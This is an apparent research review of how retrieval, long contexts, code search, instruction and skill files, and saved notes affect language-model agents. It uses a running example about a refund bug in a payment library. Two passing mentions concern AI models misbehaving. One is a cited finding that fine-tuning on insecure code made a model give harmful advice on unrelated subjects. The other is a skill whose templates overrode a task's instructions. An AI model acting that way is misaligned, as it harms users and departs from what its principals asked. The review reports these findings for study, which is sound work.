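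Perplexity hides this weakness because it averages over every token, and many tokens can be predicted from familiar phrasing. The model also can't reason about what the lookup finds, because the retrieved passages never enter the context and the lookup changes the probabilities only after the model has computed its own. Even when Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the store, Llama 3 8B's score on HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, rose only from 25% to 50%.

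### Stores that improve reasoning scores

Ordinary retrieval can do better if the store is good enough. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, built MassiveDS, a store of 1.4 trillion tokens. Retrieval helped a lot on factual questions, where Llama 2 7B with less than a tenth of the store beat Llama 2 13B without retrieval. On MMLU, which needs more reasoning, scores rose steadily as the store grew, but retrieval never made a smaller model outscore a larger one. On medical exam questions, only the weakest model clearly benefited.

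Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, got more from a smaller store. For CompactDS, they filtered a web crawl from 894 billion words down to 172 billion and added textbooks, mathematics pages, academic papers and forum answers. The total was 380 billion words. They then gave two Llama models ten passages per question, with these results:

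| Test | 8B alone | 8B with retrieval | 70B alone | 70B with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (exam questions in 14 subjects) | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| AGI Eval (admission tests such as the SAT and LSAT) | 56.2% | 58.9% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| GPQA physics (graduate level) | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| GPQA biology | 47.4% | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
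| GPQA chemistry | 25.7% | 29.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

The pattern makes sense if passages mainly supply missing facts and methods. Scores rose most on MMLU Pro, whose questions often depend on a textbook definition or formula. They rose little on AGI Eval, probably because many admission-test questions already contain all the information needed to answer them. The type of text also mattered. In a separate test with the 8B model, retrieving only from mathematics pages raised the MATH score to 52.7%, while retrieving only from educational text lowered it slightly, to 45.9%.

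Retrieval can also hurt a stronger model. The 70B model had much more knowledge to begin with, but retrieval lowered its GPQA scores in all three subjects. Retrieval did help QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, raising its score from 58.1% to 63.1% on a subset of GPQA and from 91.0% to 93.2% on a subset of MATH.

Some of these gains may come from near-copies of the test questions. Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph from CompactDS only if more than 70% of its 13-word sequences overlapped with those of a question, so a worked solution to a very similar problem could have stayed in. They used a stricter filter for web search, which lowered its MMLU Pro score by 3.6 points. CompactDS beat Google Search on average, but the comparison may therefore be somewhat unfair to Google.

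### A lookup table inside the model

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup module built into the model itself and developed at the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. For each new token, Engram uses the last two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", to look up a list of numbers in a large table. A gate compares this entry with the model's internal state and shrinks the entry towards zero if the two don't match. The result enters the network at the second and fifteenth of its 30 layers, and the later layers compute with it.

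The table's entries are weights learned in training along with the rest of the model, so adding the cents rule to the table would take further training.

To test the design, the researchers trained two models with 26.7 billion weights each on the same text, using the same amount of computation per token. One had 5.7 billion of its weights in the Engram table. It scored 55.9% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9% for the other model, and 30.7% on MATH, compared with 28.3%. The gains on factual questions were smaller, at 1.9 points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so chance could account for some of these differences.

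Surprisingly, the lookup table helped reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model uses its early layers to assemble familiar phrases, and that the table does some of this work, which frees more layers for reasoning. In one earlier analysis, a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales. Consistent with their argument, the internal states at layer 5 of the Engram model, which has the table, most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. Switching the table off after training cut the TriviaQA score to 29% of its former level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Making the table too large hurt performance. In smaller models, prediction was best with 20% to 25% of the spare weights (those that a given token doesn't use) in the table.

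Engram and the nearest-neighbour model both use the preceding text to look up material. Engram adds the result early enough for the model to reason with it, while the nearest-neighbour model adds it after the reasoning is over, and this difference is probably important.

### Distracting passages

Current models are fairly good at ignoring plainly irrelevant text. In *IRB* (2026), frontier models given the wrong passages often declined to answer or answered correctly from the knowledge in their weights. A strict prompt can prevent a model from using that knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) told a model to answer only from the context and gave it three true but off-topic passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without any passages.

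Passages closer to the topic cause more trouble. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash on questions about fast-changing subjects. The models received the right documents mixed with outdated, irrelevant or invented ones. Re-ranking the documents, filtering them or organising the evidence first never raised accuracy to the level the models reached with the right documents alone.

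For Lark, the most likely distraction is the version 3 manual. Its statement that amounts are in dollars is true for version 3 but not for version 4. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested such passages on six open models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using questions each model could answer correctly on its own. A true statement about the wrong year, place or person led the models to a particular wrong answer 29.3% of the time. When the correct passage was also present, this happened 0.9% of the time.

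A false statement about the right subject misled the models more often, 75.4% of the time by itself and 21.0% of the time alongside the correct passage. When both passages were present, the rate was 38.1% with the false one first and 3.9% with the correct one first. Telling the models to use only text that applied to the question roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, but mainly because the models declined to answer more often.

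These results are reassuring about old manuals, as long as the search also finds the new one. But every out-of-scope passage in the test stated the year, place or person it was about. A chunk of the Lark manual that has lost its "Version 3" heading would be harder for the model to reject.

### When the context contradicts the weights

A model trained before Lark 4 may have the dollar rule in its weights and the cents rule in its context. It should follow the context here, but when the context is wrong, following it leads to errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues on questions that test a model's own knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% correctly, but only 33.7% when the context contained plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

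Models can also rely on old knowledge when they should use the context instead. A 2025 keynote, published as *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), reports that context was least effective at changing models' answers about facts that change over time. This is a problem for retrieval, because developers use it largely to update such facts.

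The weights also affect reasoning when there is no contradiction. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics with invented ones. The questions needed the same reasoning, and the text still contained everything required to answer them. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on the invented versions, by up to 15.7 points on one type of question. They rarely gave the real-world answer by mistake, so they weren't simply reciting memorised facts. Familiar material apparently makes reasoning easier in some other way. A model may therefore reason less reliably about a new library such as Lark than about a well-known one, even with equally good documentation.

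### Long inputs

Putting the whole manual into the context avoids a failed search, but the extra length itself can hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, questions and code. As the input grew, performance dropped by 13.9% to 85%, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Placing the evidence right before the question didn't prevent the drop, but asking the model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem helped.

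Later work suggests that length matters most when the evidence is scattered. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) collected 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested four models on them, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Longer contexts lowered scores only a little when the evidence was in one place, but sharply when it was spread across the text. Scores also fell as questions required more dependent steps, and doubling the number of steps went with about the same drop as doubling the length. In the Lark manual, the cents rule and the time-zone rule may be a hundred pages apart, so the evidence for task C is scattered.

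Models can also find a fact in a long text but fail to follow how things change over the course of it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other leading models on inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models recalled facts almost perfectly, but they often did no better than simple baselines at working out which cup hid a ball after a long series of swaps, or how many coins were in each pile after many transfers. The researchers told them not to use code, which would make both tasks easy for an agent.

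Shortening the context is one remedy. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frequent compaction, which replaces earlier text with something shorter, reduced accuracy little or not at all on a broad range of long tasks.

### What supplied text can add to reasoning

Supplied text helps most when the model lacks one particular thing and can do the rest itself. The missing item may be a premise (such as the fact that moons orbit planets), a formula, or a worked method. In DeR2, questions that asked for a derived formula gained most from the list of concepts. The need for a worked method probably explains why mathematics pages helped with competition problems. In each case, it helps to supply the missing item in a short, direct form. In DeR2, the list of concepts raised the average score by 19.5 points, while the documents containing those concepts raised it by only 7.

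More text doesn't help when a model's difficulty is with the reasoning. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on true-or-false problems in Prolog, a logic programming language. The prompts contained all the facts and rules, so there was nothing left to retrieve, and they were well within the models' context limits. Every model was almost perfect on short chains of deduction, but most declined sharply beyond ten steps, and several fell close to chance accuracy. GPT-5.5 remained highly accurate until 16 steps.

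The release note should therefore help a lot with Question B, because it supplies the missing premise and leaves only a step or two of reasoning. Task C is harder because, even with both rules in its context, the model has to apply the cents rule wherever an amount enters the report and the time-zone rule wherever a date does.

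## Why code is a hard case

Task C, like most programming work, takes place in a repository, which holds a program's files and the record of changes to them. Most of the tests so far used articles, stories or papers, in which a passage often makes sense by itself. A passage of code often makes sense only alongside other files, because what it does depends on them.

### Spread over many files

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark for bug fixing, uses twelve popular Python repositories. They average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests, but the programmers' own fixes changed an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files.

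Code files refer to each other by name. A function in one file can call a function in another, and a class (a template for a kind of object) can inherit behaviour from a parent class defined elsewhere. Following such a link requires an exact match, as *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) points out, but embedding search returns similar text. Plain text search finds exact matches but doesn't distinguish a function's definition from its uses. In an example from *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* (2026), a search for where getUser is defined returns every line that mentions it. A language server, a program that parses the code, can return just the definition.

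Some of what a programmer needs to know isn't in any file, because teams pass on habits in code reviews and never write them down. According to *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a model new to a codebase has to work these habits out by trial and error, and it often ends up in the wrong file. The code also keeps changing, and when an agent edits a file, any existing index of that file becomes out of date.

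One example is a bug in the Lark library itself. A customer returns one of two lunches from a $25 order. The refund is correct, but the email about it shows $1,250.00 instead of $12.50. The shop reports that "the refund email shows the wrong amount for a partly refunded order".

| File | What it does | Similarity to the report |
|---|---|---|
| refund_email.py | Writes the email, using format_amount to print the refund | High |
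| test_refund_email.py | Tests the email for full refunds | High |
| refund.py | Creates refunds, using split_evenly for part of an order | High |
| money.py | Defines format_amount and a type called Cents | Low |
| allocation.py | Defines split_evenly, which divides a total into equal shares | Very low |

The error is in allocation.py. Lark 4 labels amounts with the type Cents, and format_amount divides a labelled amount by a hundred but still treats a plain number as dollars, as in version 3. A full refund copies the labelled amount of the original payment, so its email is right. A partial refund gets its amount from split_evenly, which returns a plain 1250, so format_amount treats it as 1,250 dollars. The fix is one line that adds the label.

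Since allocation.py never mentions refunds, emails or orders, a search using the bug report would rank it low. The files at the top could even lead to a bad fix. A model that saw only refund_email.py might divide by a hundred there, which would correct the partial refunds but make every full refund a hundred times too small. Test files are a common distraction in real repositories too. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that embedding search ranked a test file first for 59% of a set of bug reports, and BM25 did so for 34%.

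### Gold documents and retrieved ones

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured how much retrieval helps with programming. Its 25 million documents come from five sources: solved programming problems, tutorials, Python library documentation, Stack Overflow posts, and GitHub files. For most tasks, it also identifies "gold" documents, which contain what the solution needs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the "retrieved" column shows the result for the best of five search methods.

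| Task | Model | No documents | Retrieved | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science with common libraries (DS-1000) | GPT-3.5 | 43.7 | 37.4 | 42.9 |
| Problems using rare libraries (ODEX-hard) | GPT-3.5 | 17.2 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Writing a missing function (RepoEval) | GPT-3.5 | 23.9 | 49.6 | 39.1 |
| Fixing a reported bug (SWE-bench Lite) | GPT-4o | 2.3 | 21.7 | 30.7 |

Documentation didn't help with common libraries, probably because the model already knew them, and the wrong pages did some harm. It seemed to help with rare libraries, and Lark is in the same situation. But the scores on that set are all multiples of 1/29, so it apparently has only 29 problems, and the model solved just two more of them with documentation.

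On RepoEval, retrieved code helped more than the gold snippets, perhaps because it gave the model more of the surrounding program. Retrieval helped only when it included code from the same repository. GPT-4o solved 62.2% of the problems with this local code, 30.3% with documents from the five general sources, and 32.4% without retrieval. Adding the general documents to the local code lowered the score to 54.2%.

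Bug fixing shows the clearest gap between scores with retrieved documents and scores with gold documents, at nine points. The gold documents here are the files that the real fix edited, so they also show where to make the change. All of these scores depend on sampling 21 answers for each bug and taking a majority vote, without which GPT-4o stayed at 1% to 2%.

The original SWE-bench experiments of 2023 used no such voting and no tools. A program used the bug report as a BM25 query and pasted as many of the top-ranked files into the prompt as would fit. Jimenez and colleagues considered embeddings unsuitable for such long documents.

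| Limit on retrieved text (tokens) | Needed files found | Bugs fixed by Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 29.6% | 1.96% |
| 27,000 | 44.4% | 1.87% |
| 50,000 | 51.1% | 1.22% |

The model fixed fewer bugs as the search found more of the right files, because the extra files also brought in more irrelevant code. Better search alone would not have made these models useful. Given exactly the files that the real fix edited (the "oracle" setting), Claude 2 fixed 4.8% of the bugs, and hiding everything except the lines around the edits raised this to 5.9%.

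### Agents that search for themselves

Today's coding agents list folders, open files, edit them and run tests, rather than depending on one search. They look for text with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given string. For the Lark bug, an agent could search for "refund" and open refund_email.py. There it would see format_amount, search for that name, and learn that plain numbers count as dollars. It could then trace the refund's amount through refund.py to split_evenly, and check its fix with a short test of a partial refund.

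Code contains many of the clues that repeated search needs, because a call has to include the name of the function it uses. This is probably the main reason simple text search works so much better on code than on the oblique queries described earlier.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works this way. A third-party summary of the company's September 2025 account, *effective context engineering for ai agents*, says that the agent loads a file of project instructions at the start and finds everything else with file-name patterns and grep. This avoids out-of-date indexes, but exploring is slower than looking things up in an index, and an agent without good guidance can fill its context with dead ends. The summary recommends retrieving some material in advance and letting the agent find the rest.

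Vendors' reports helped make the case against indexes. Xue and colleagues at Ant Group cite a 2025 report by the company Augment Code, which found that embeddings were not the bottleneck for its bug-fixing agent because grep and a file finder were enough. Yet embedding models had beaten BM25 by wide margins on code search benchmarks. To explain the discrepancy, Xue's team collected 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python repositories and tested how well each search method found the source files that each change edited.

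Much of the embedding models' lead came from how earlier comparisons were run. They often split files into small chunks for both methods, which suits embedding models but hurts BM25. Some also counted edited test files as correct results, and embedding search tends to rank test files highly. When BM25 searched whole files and only source files counted as correct, the lead shrank to between 3 and 13 points. The scores below are nDCG@10 on a scale of 0 to 100.

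| Source of the description | Embedding search | BM25 | BM25 with guessed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected bug reports, 2013–23 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| Programmers' descriptions, 2022 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 63.5 |
| Programmers' descriptions, 2023 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 60.3 |
| Programmers' descriptions, 2026 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 65.1 |

For the last column, a language model read the description and listed function names, file names and error terms that the code might contain, and BM25 searched for those as well. BM25 then led in every row, though only the lead in the first row was statistically clear. The same words helped embedding search much less.

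The guesses may depend on the model having been trained on these popular repositories. The method still worked on changes made after the model's release, so the model had not memorised the answers, but it could have learned the repositories' vocabulary. For a private library like Lark, it might guess format_amount but would be unlikely to guess split_evenly.

Combining the two rankings is a cheap improvement. Reciprocal rank fusion, the method in this test, gives each file a score of

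1/(c + rank by keywords) + 1/(c + rank by embeddings)

where c is a constant, commonly 60. On 539 further descriptions that the researchers had set aside, the combination scored 55.1, against 53.3 for embeddings and 43.2 for BM25. About 30 attempts to predict which method would suit a given query produced nothing clearly better than always combining them. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) also found that no single method was best throughout, and that a simple combination beat the best single one on three kinds of task.

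For a complete agent, the search tool seems to matter less. Xue and colleagues gave one agent 96 tasks with either grep, a keyword index, an embedding index or an automatic choice between methods. The share of tasks in which it edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% across setups with three different language models. They didn't run the edited code, so these results measure whether an agent finds the right files, not whether its fix works.

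Small models are an exception. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026), agents trained to use semantic search found the right files more accurately than agents trained to use grep, at every stage of training. Using grep requires a model to guess the repository's own terms, and small models are presumably worse at that. The two results are consistent if a strong model can work out on its own what the embedding index would have added.

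### Instruction files

Agents can also use notes that programmers write for them. More than 60,000 public repositories contain a file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of each session. The file typically describes how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 138 from less familiar repositories whose developers had written context files such as AGENTS.md. When the agents generated the files themselves, the success rate fell by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while costs rose by 20% and 23%. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19%. None of these changes in success rate was statistically significant, but the developers'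 files did significantly better than the generated ones.

The files did change the agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. But descriptions of the repository's layout didn't help them reach the relevant files sooner, presumably because an agent can list the folders itself.

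In a smaller study, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, with and without a context file. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. More usefully, it found that in the near misses the agents had mostly chosen a poor design or made a mistake in the details, which no fact about the repository would have fixed.

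The effect on running time and the amount of text the agent writes is less settled. Khatri reports that *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that the files reduced both. Khatri saw something similar in one repository, whose file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this result comes from only five tasks.

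A warning like that is hard to infer from the code, as is a rule that money in Lark must always carry the Cents label. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to this kind of information. Newer models may also need less instruction in general. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's built-in instructions for its more advanced models.

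### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or reference documents. The agent first reads only each skill's name and a short description, then loads the rest if the skill looks relevant. Two large benchmarks produced very different results on how much skills help.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without expert-chosen skills. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The rate rose by 28.8 points in natural science but by only 11.6 in software engineering, one of the smallest gains, perhaps because models already know a lot about programming. When three of the agents wrote their own skills before starting, they did 8 to 12 points worse than with none. Some of those skills contained errors stated with confidence, and writing them took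 effort away from the task.

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public programming skills, each on ten tasks written by a model. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Four skills helped significantly, two did harm, and 92 had no significant effect. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of 98 skills would appear significant by chance alone, so some of those six results may be accidents. The strongest looks real because it has a clear explanation. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the score by 17.7 points because, without it, half of the runs wrote their own substitute for the library. One of the harmful skills lowered the score by 17 points, and in the records of the runs, a skill's templates overrode the task's instructions.

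Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which raises their average, and their tasks more often needed specialist knowledge. Han, Zhang and colleagues wrote tasks to suit each skill, which should also have favoured the skills, but their agents already passed three-quarters of the checks without skills. An installed library of mixed quality is probably closer to the second case. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence for skills comes from tests in which somebody had already picked the right skill for the task.

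Results for single skills are even less reliable than the averages. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed SkillsBench and found fewer apparent losses than random variation between runs alone would produce. In SWE-Skills-Bench, 40 of the 98 skills switched between helping and hurting when the same model ran in different agent software. *Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) likewise found that a skill's ranking with one web-development model was a poor predictor of its ranking with another. Among the skills that helped, rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples.

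### Searching past sessions

In July 2026, the blogger theahura (2026) reported in *Agentics* that letting an agent search its earlier sessions brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks, provided that the agent had other context. The sessions seemed worth searching because they contain the agent's reasoning, its failed attempts and the programmer's corrections. Theahura's company sells agent tools and had built a product around the idea, so this was not the result it wanted. The post describes many months of testing with and without the search but gives no figures.

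According to the post, this is because the company's agents already write detailed documentation, commit messages and descriptions of every change. The repository therefore contains whatever mattered in a session, and the transcript mainly adds what the agent chose to leave out. Automatic summaries of company activity did little better. Staff reviewed each addition the agents proposed to their own instructions and accepted fewer than 20%.

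Summaries of earlier work did help coding agents in one controlled test. *SWE Context Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired 376 bug-fixing tasks with related earlier ones and gave five agents a short summary of the right earlier session. All five fixed more bugs, with gains of 1 to 5 percentage points, and cost less to run. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, fixed 23.4% of the bugs, up from 19.7%, and its cost per task fell from $0.67 to $0.55.

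But the earlier session was sometimes very close to the answer. By the paper's count, a single code change had resolved both the old problem and the new one in at least 113 of the 376 pairs. The agents also didn't have to find the right summary.

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, repeated part of this test on 99 of the tasks and found no gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23 bugs in a run without memory and between 22 and 24 with summaries or full transcripts of earlier work, even when the researchers supplied the right ones. Adding a full transcript raised the cost of a task by about 70%, yet agents mentioned only 27% of the file and function names in the transcript.

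The researchers then tried a stricter format, reducing each past session to about 270 tokens under four headings: where the fault was, what caused it, how the agent fixed it and how it checked the fix. If its own attempt failed a test, the agent also got a brief look at the old edits. Over three runs, the success rate was 27.6%, compared with 24.9% without memory, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.22). Cost fell by 17%.

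The evidence supports the blogger's view of raw transcripts. It is mixed for short, well-chosen summaries, with stronger evidence that they lower cost than that they increase success. Neither controlled study tested the blogger's main condition, in which the agents had already recorded the useful parts in the repository. Summaries would probably help even less there.

### Training on one codebase

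The methods so far do not change the weights, but a developer with access to them could instead train a model on the repository. *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about a repository by naming the relevant files, without searching an index. Such a model might learn that wrong amounts in Lark often start in allocation.py, a connection that similarity search misses. But it learns the files of one snapshot, so if somebody renames allocation.py, the model will keep giving the old name until it is retrained.

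*SERA* (2026) trains the whole agent, using thousands of generated examples of an agent working in a given codebase. The method doesn't need tests to check each example, so it works on private code that has few tests. To study specialisation, the project varied the share of training examples that came from Django, a popular web framework. This measures what specialised data adds to training, but not whether a specialised agent beats an ordinary one with good search.

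The results on search suggest that such training could help a model find code. BM25 did best when a model could guess the names in the code, and a model trained on Lark could guess split_evenly. Grep would then find the current version of the function, so the weights wouldn't need to hold its exact text. Training on worked examples might also reduce the errors of design and detail that Khatri found, which no instruction file could fix. A stronger general model might reduce them just as well.

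Training on a single codebase is also risky because the model can learn the code's bad habits along with its good ones. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* cites experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. An ordinary repository is much less extreme than that training data, but a developer would still have to test the model on more than Lark.

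## Agents that learn by keeping notes

Most agents today have fixed weights, so they can learn from experience only through text that they or their software save in one session and add to the context of a later one. Searching old transcripts did little to help coding agents, but transcripts are the crudest form of saved experience.

### Writing, retrieving and reusing

Suppose an agent answers support requests about Lark and receives question B. After an hour it works out that the shop's invoice program reads cents as dollars. When the session ends, all that survives is what went into an external store, in one or more of these forms:

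| Form | What it holds | How a later session gets it | Lark example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Every message, action and result | Search | The whole hour spent on the $1,250 lunch |
| Note | An observation, plan or rule the agent chose to save | The agent opens the file, or a search returns it | "Total 100 times too high: program reads Lark 4 cents as dollars" |
| Rule list | Short rules, revised after each task | Usually whole, at the start | "Check the unit before calculating with an amount" |
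| Skill file | Instructions for one kind of task | The agent loads it if the description looks relevant | How to find leftover version 3 code |
| Wiki | Linked pages arranged by topic | The agent follows the links | A page on amounts, with links to refunds and invoices |
| Opening text | A short summary or index | The software adds it to every session | "For wrong amounts, see amounts.md" |

Four of these (logs, notes, wikis and opening text) are the layers that Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026).

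The agent first has to write the note, so it must decide what will matter before it knows what comes next. If it writes down a rule, it is guessing that the same pattern will turn up again. Two weeks later, another shop reports that a $3 refund appears as $300. The new session has to retrieve the note, either through a search or because the opening text points to it. Applying the note then takes some reasoning, because it is about invoices and the complaint is about a refund. If the note helps, the agent can add that the rule covers refunds too.

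Writing, finding and applying a note can each fail. The agent might have written only that a customer was confused about an invoice. A search for "refund" might miss a note that says "total". Or the model might apply the rule to a shop that still runs version 3, where amounts are in dollars.

### Six tasks with something to learn

A rising success rate doesn't prove that saved experience helps, because the later tasks may be easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a test, CL-Bench, that distinguishes learning from experience from the effect of easier tasks. It covers six kinds of work: software engineering, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. In each, the agent works through a sequence of problems that share a structure it isn't told about, such as the layout of a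 codebase or an opponent's strategy. This structure is too specific to the task for a model to know from training. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help.

In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each. The reward is the share of those queries left unused. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in integer cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that learns the names and units early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

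In the radio task, the agent benefits from a different kind of memory. It receives 90 scans of a band 168 MHz wide and reports which parts of the band are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long stretches, and the agent can keep the silent ones on its map only if it remembers earlier scans.

To measure learning, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. The gain on problem t is

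gain = reward with history − reward without history

Whatever makes a problem easy or hard affects both terms, so the difference isolates the effect of experience. To compare tasks with different scales, they divided the average gain by the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with history − average without) / (maximum − average without)

A system that averages 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a normalised gain of 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%.

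The tests covered several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context. With a notepad, the model keeps its own notes, which the software shows it at every step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most similar ones. ACE keeps a "playbook" of rules and revises it after each problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex each kept one long conversation and summarised the older parts as it grew.

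In the table, reward is calculated with the same formula but always by subtracting the score of GPT-5.4 without history, so that it reflects how well a system did overall. Cost is the average per run.

| System | Model | Gain | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 22.3% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 19.0% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 15.1% | $18.3 |
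| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 10.2% | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 3.5% | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | 8.0% | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 6.6% | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | −0.2% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 4.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 8.0% | $14.3 |
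| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | −5.6% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but this is too strong for Mem0. Mem0 ran on GPT-5.4, where it matched the full history's 20.1% gain at the same cost. The full history's top gain of 25.4% came with Claude Sonnet 4.6. ACE did much worse than the full history on GPT-5.4 and cost more than three times as much. The notepad did worse than the full history with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 but slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that last difference was within the margin of error.

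Results also varied widely between the tasks in the average. With the full history, Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned to forecast sales and to map the radio band. In the database task, it gained much of its advantage because the version without history often scored zero. It learned very little about the codebase, poker or disease outbreaks. The outbreak data contained misleading correlations, which seem to have fooled every system.

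Agents often held on to early mistakes about the database even after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong. They also relied too heavily on the last few problems and ignored relevant older ones. The memory systems sometimes stored general rules that the evidence didn't support.

Asawa and colleagues traced some of this to a tradeoff between carrying over old knowledge and picking up new information when conditions change, as in the database migration. They measured how much experience helped on the first problem under the new conditions, before any feedback about them, and how much it helped on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying over old knowledge but slower to pick up new information. The pattern was reversed with the full history or Claude Code. ACE carried over almost nothing, as did GPT-5.4 with the full history.

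Keeping the full history had an advantage in CL-Bench because each sequence has only tens of problems. The history of an agent that works for months will outgrow any context window, so the agent has to select or summarise. None of the systems updated its weights, so CL-Bench doesn't yet show how training would compare.

### Stronger models keep better notes

The models in CL-Bench's table are no longer the best available, and newer ones keep notes differently. Anthropic repeated the database task with its own models. Each question began a new session, and the only thing carried over was a folder of notes. After each answer the agent saw the correct one and could write something down. PyTorchKR gives these average rewards:

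| Model | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

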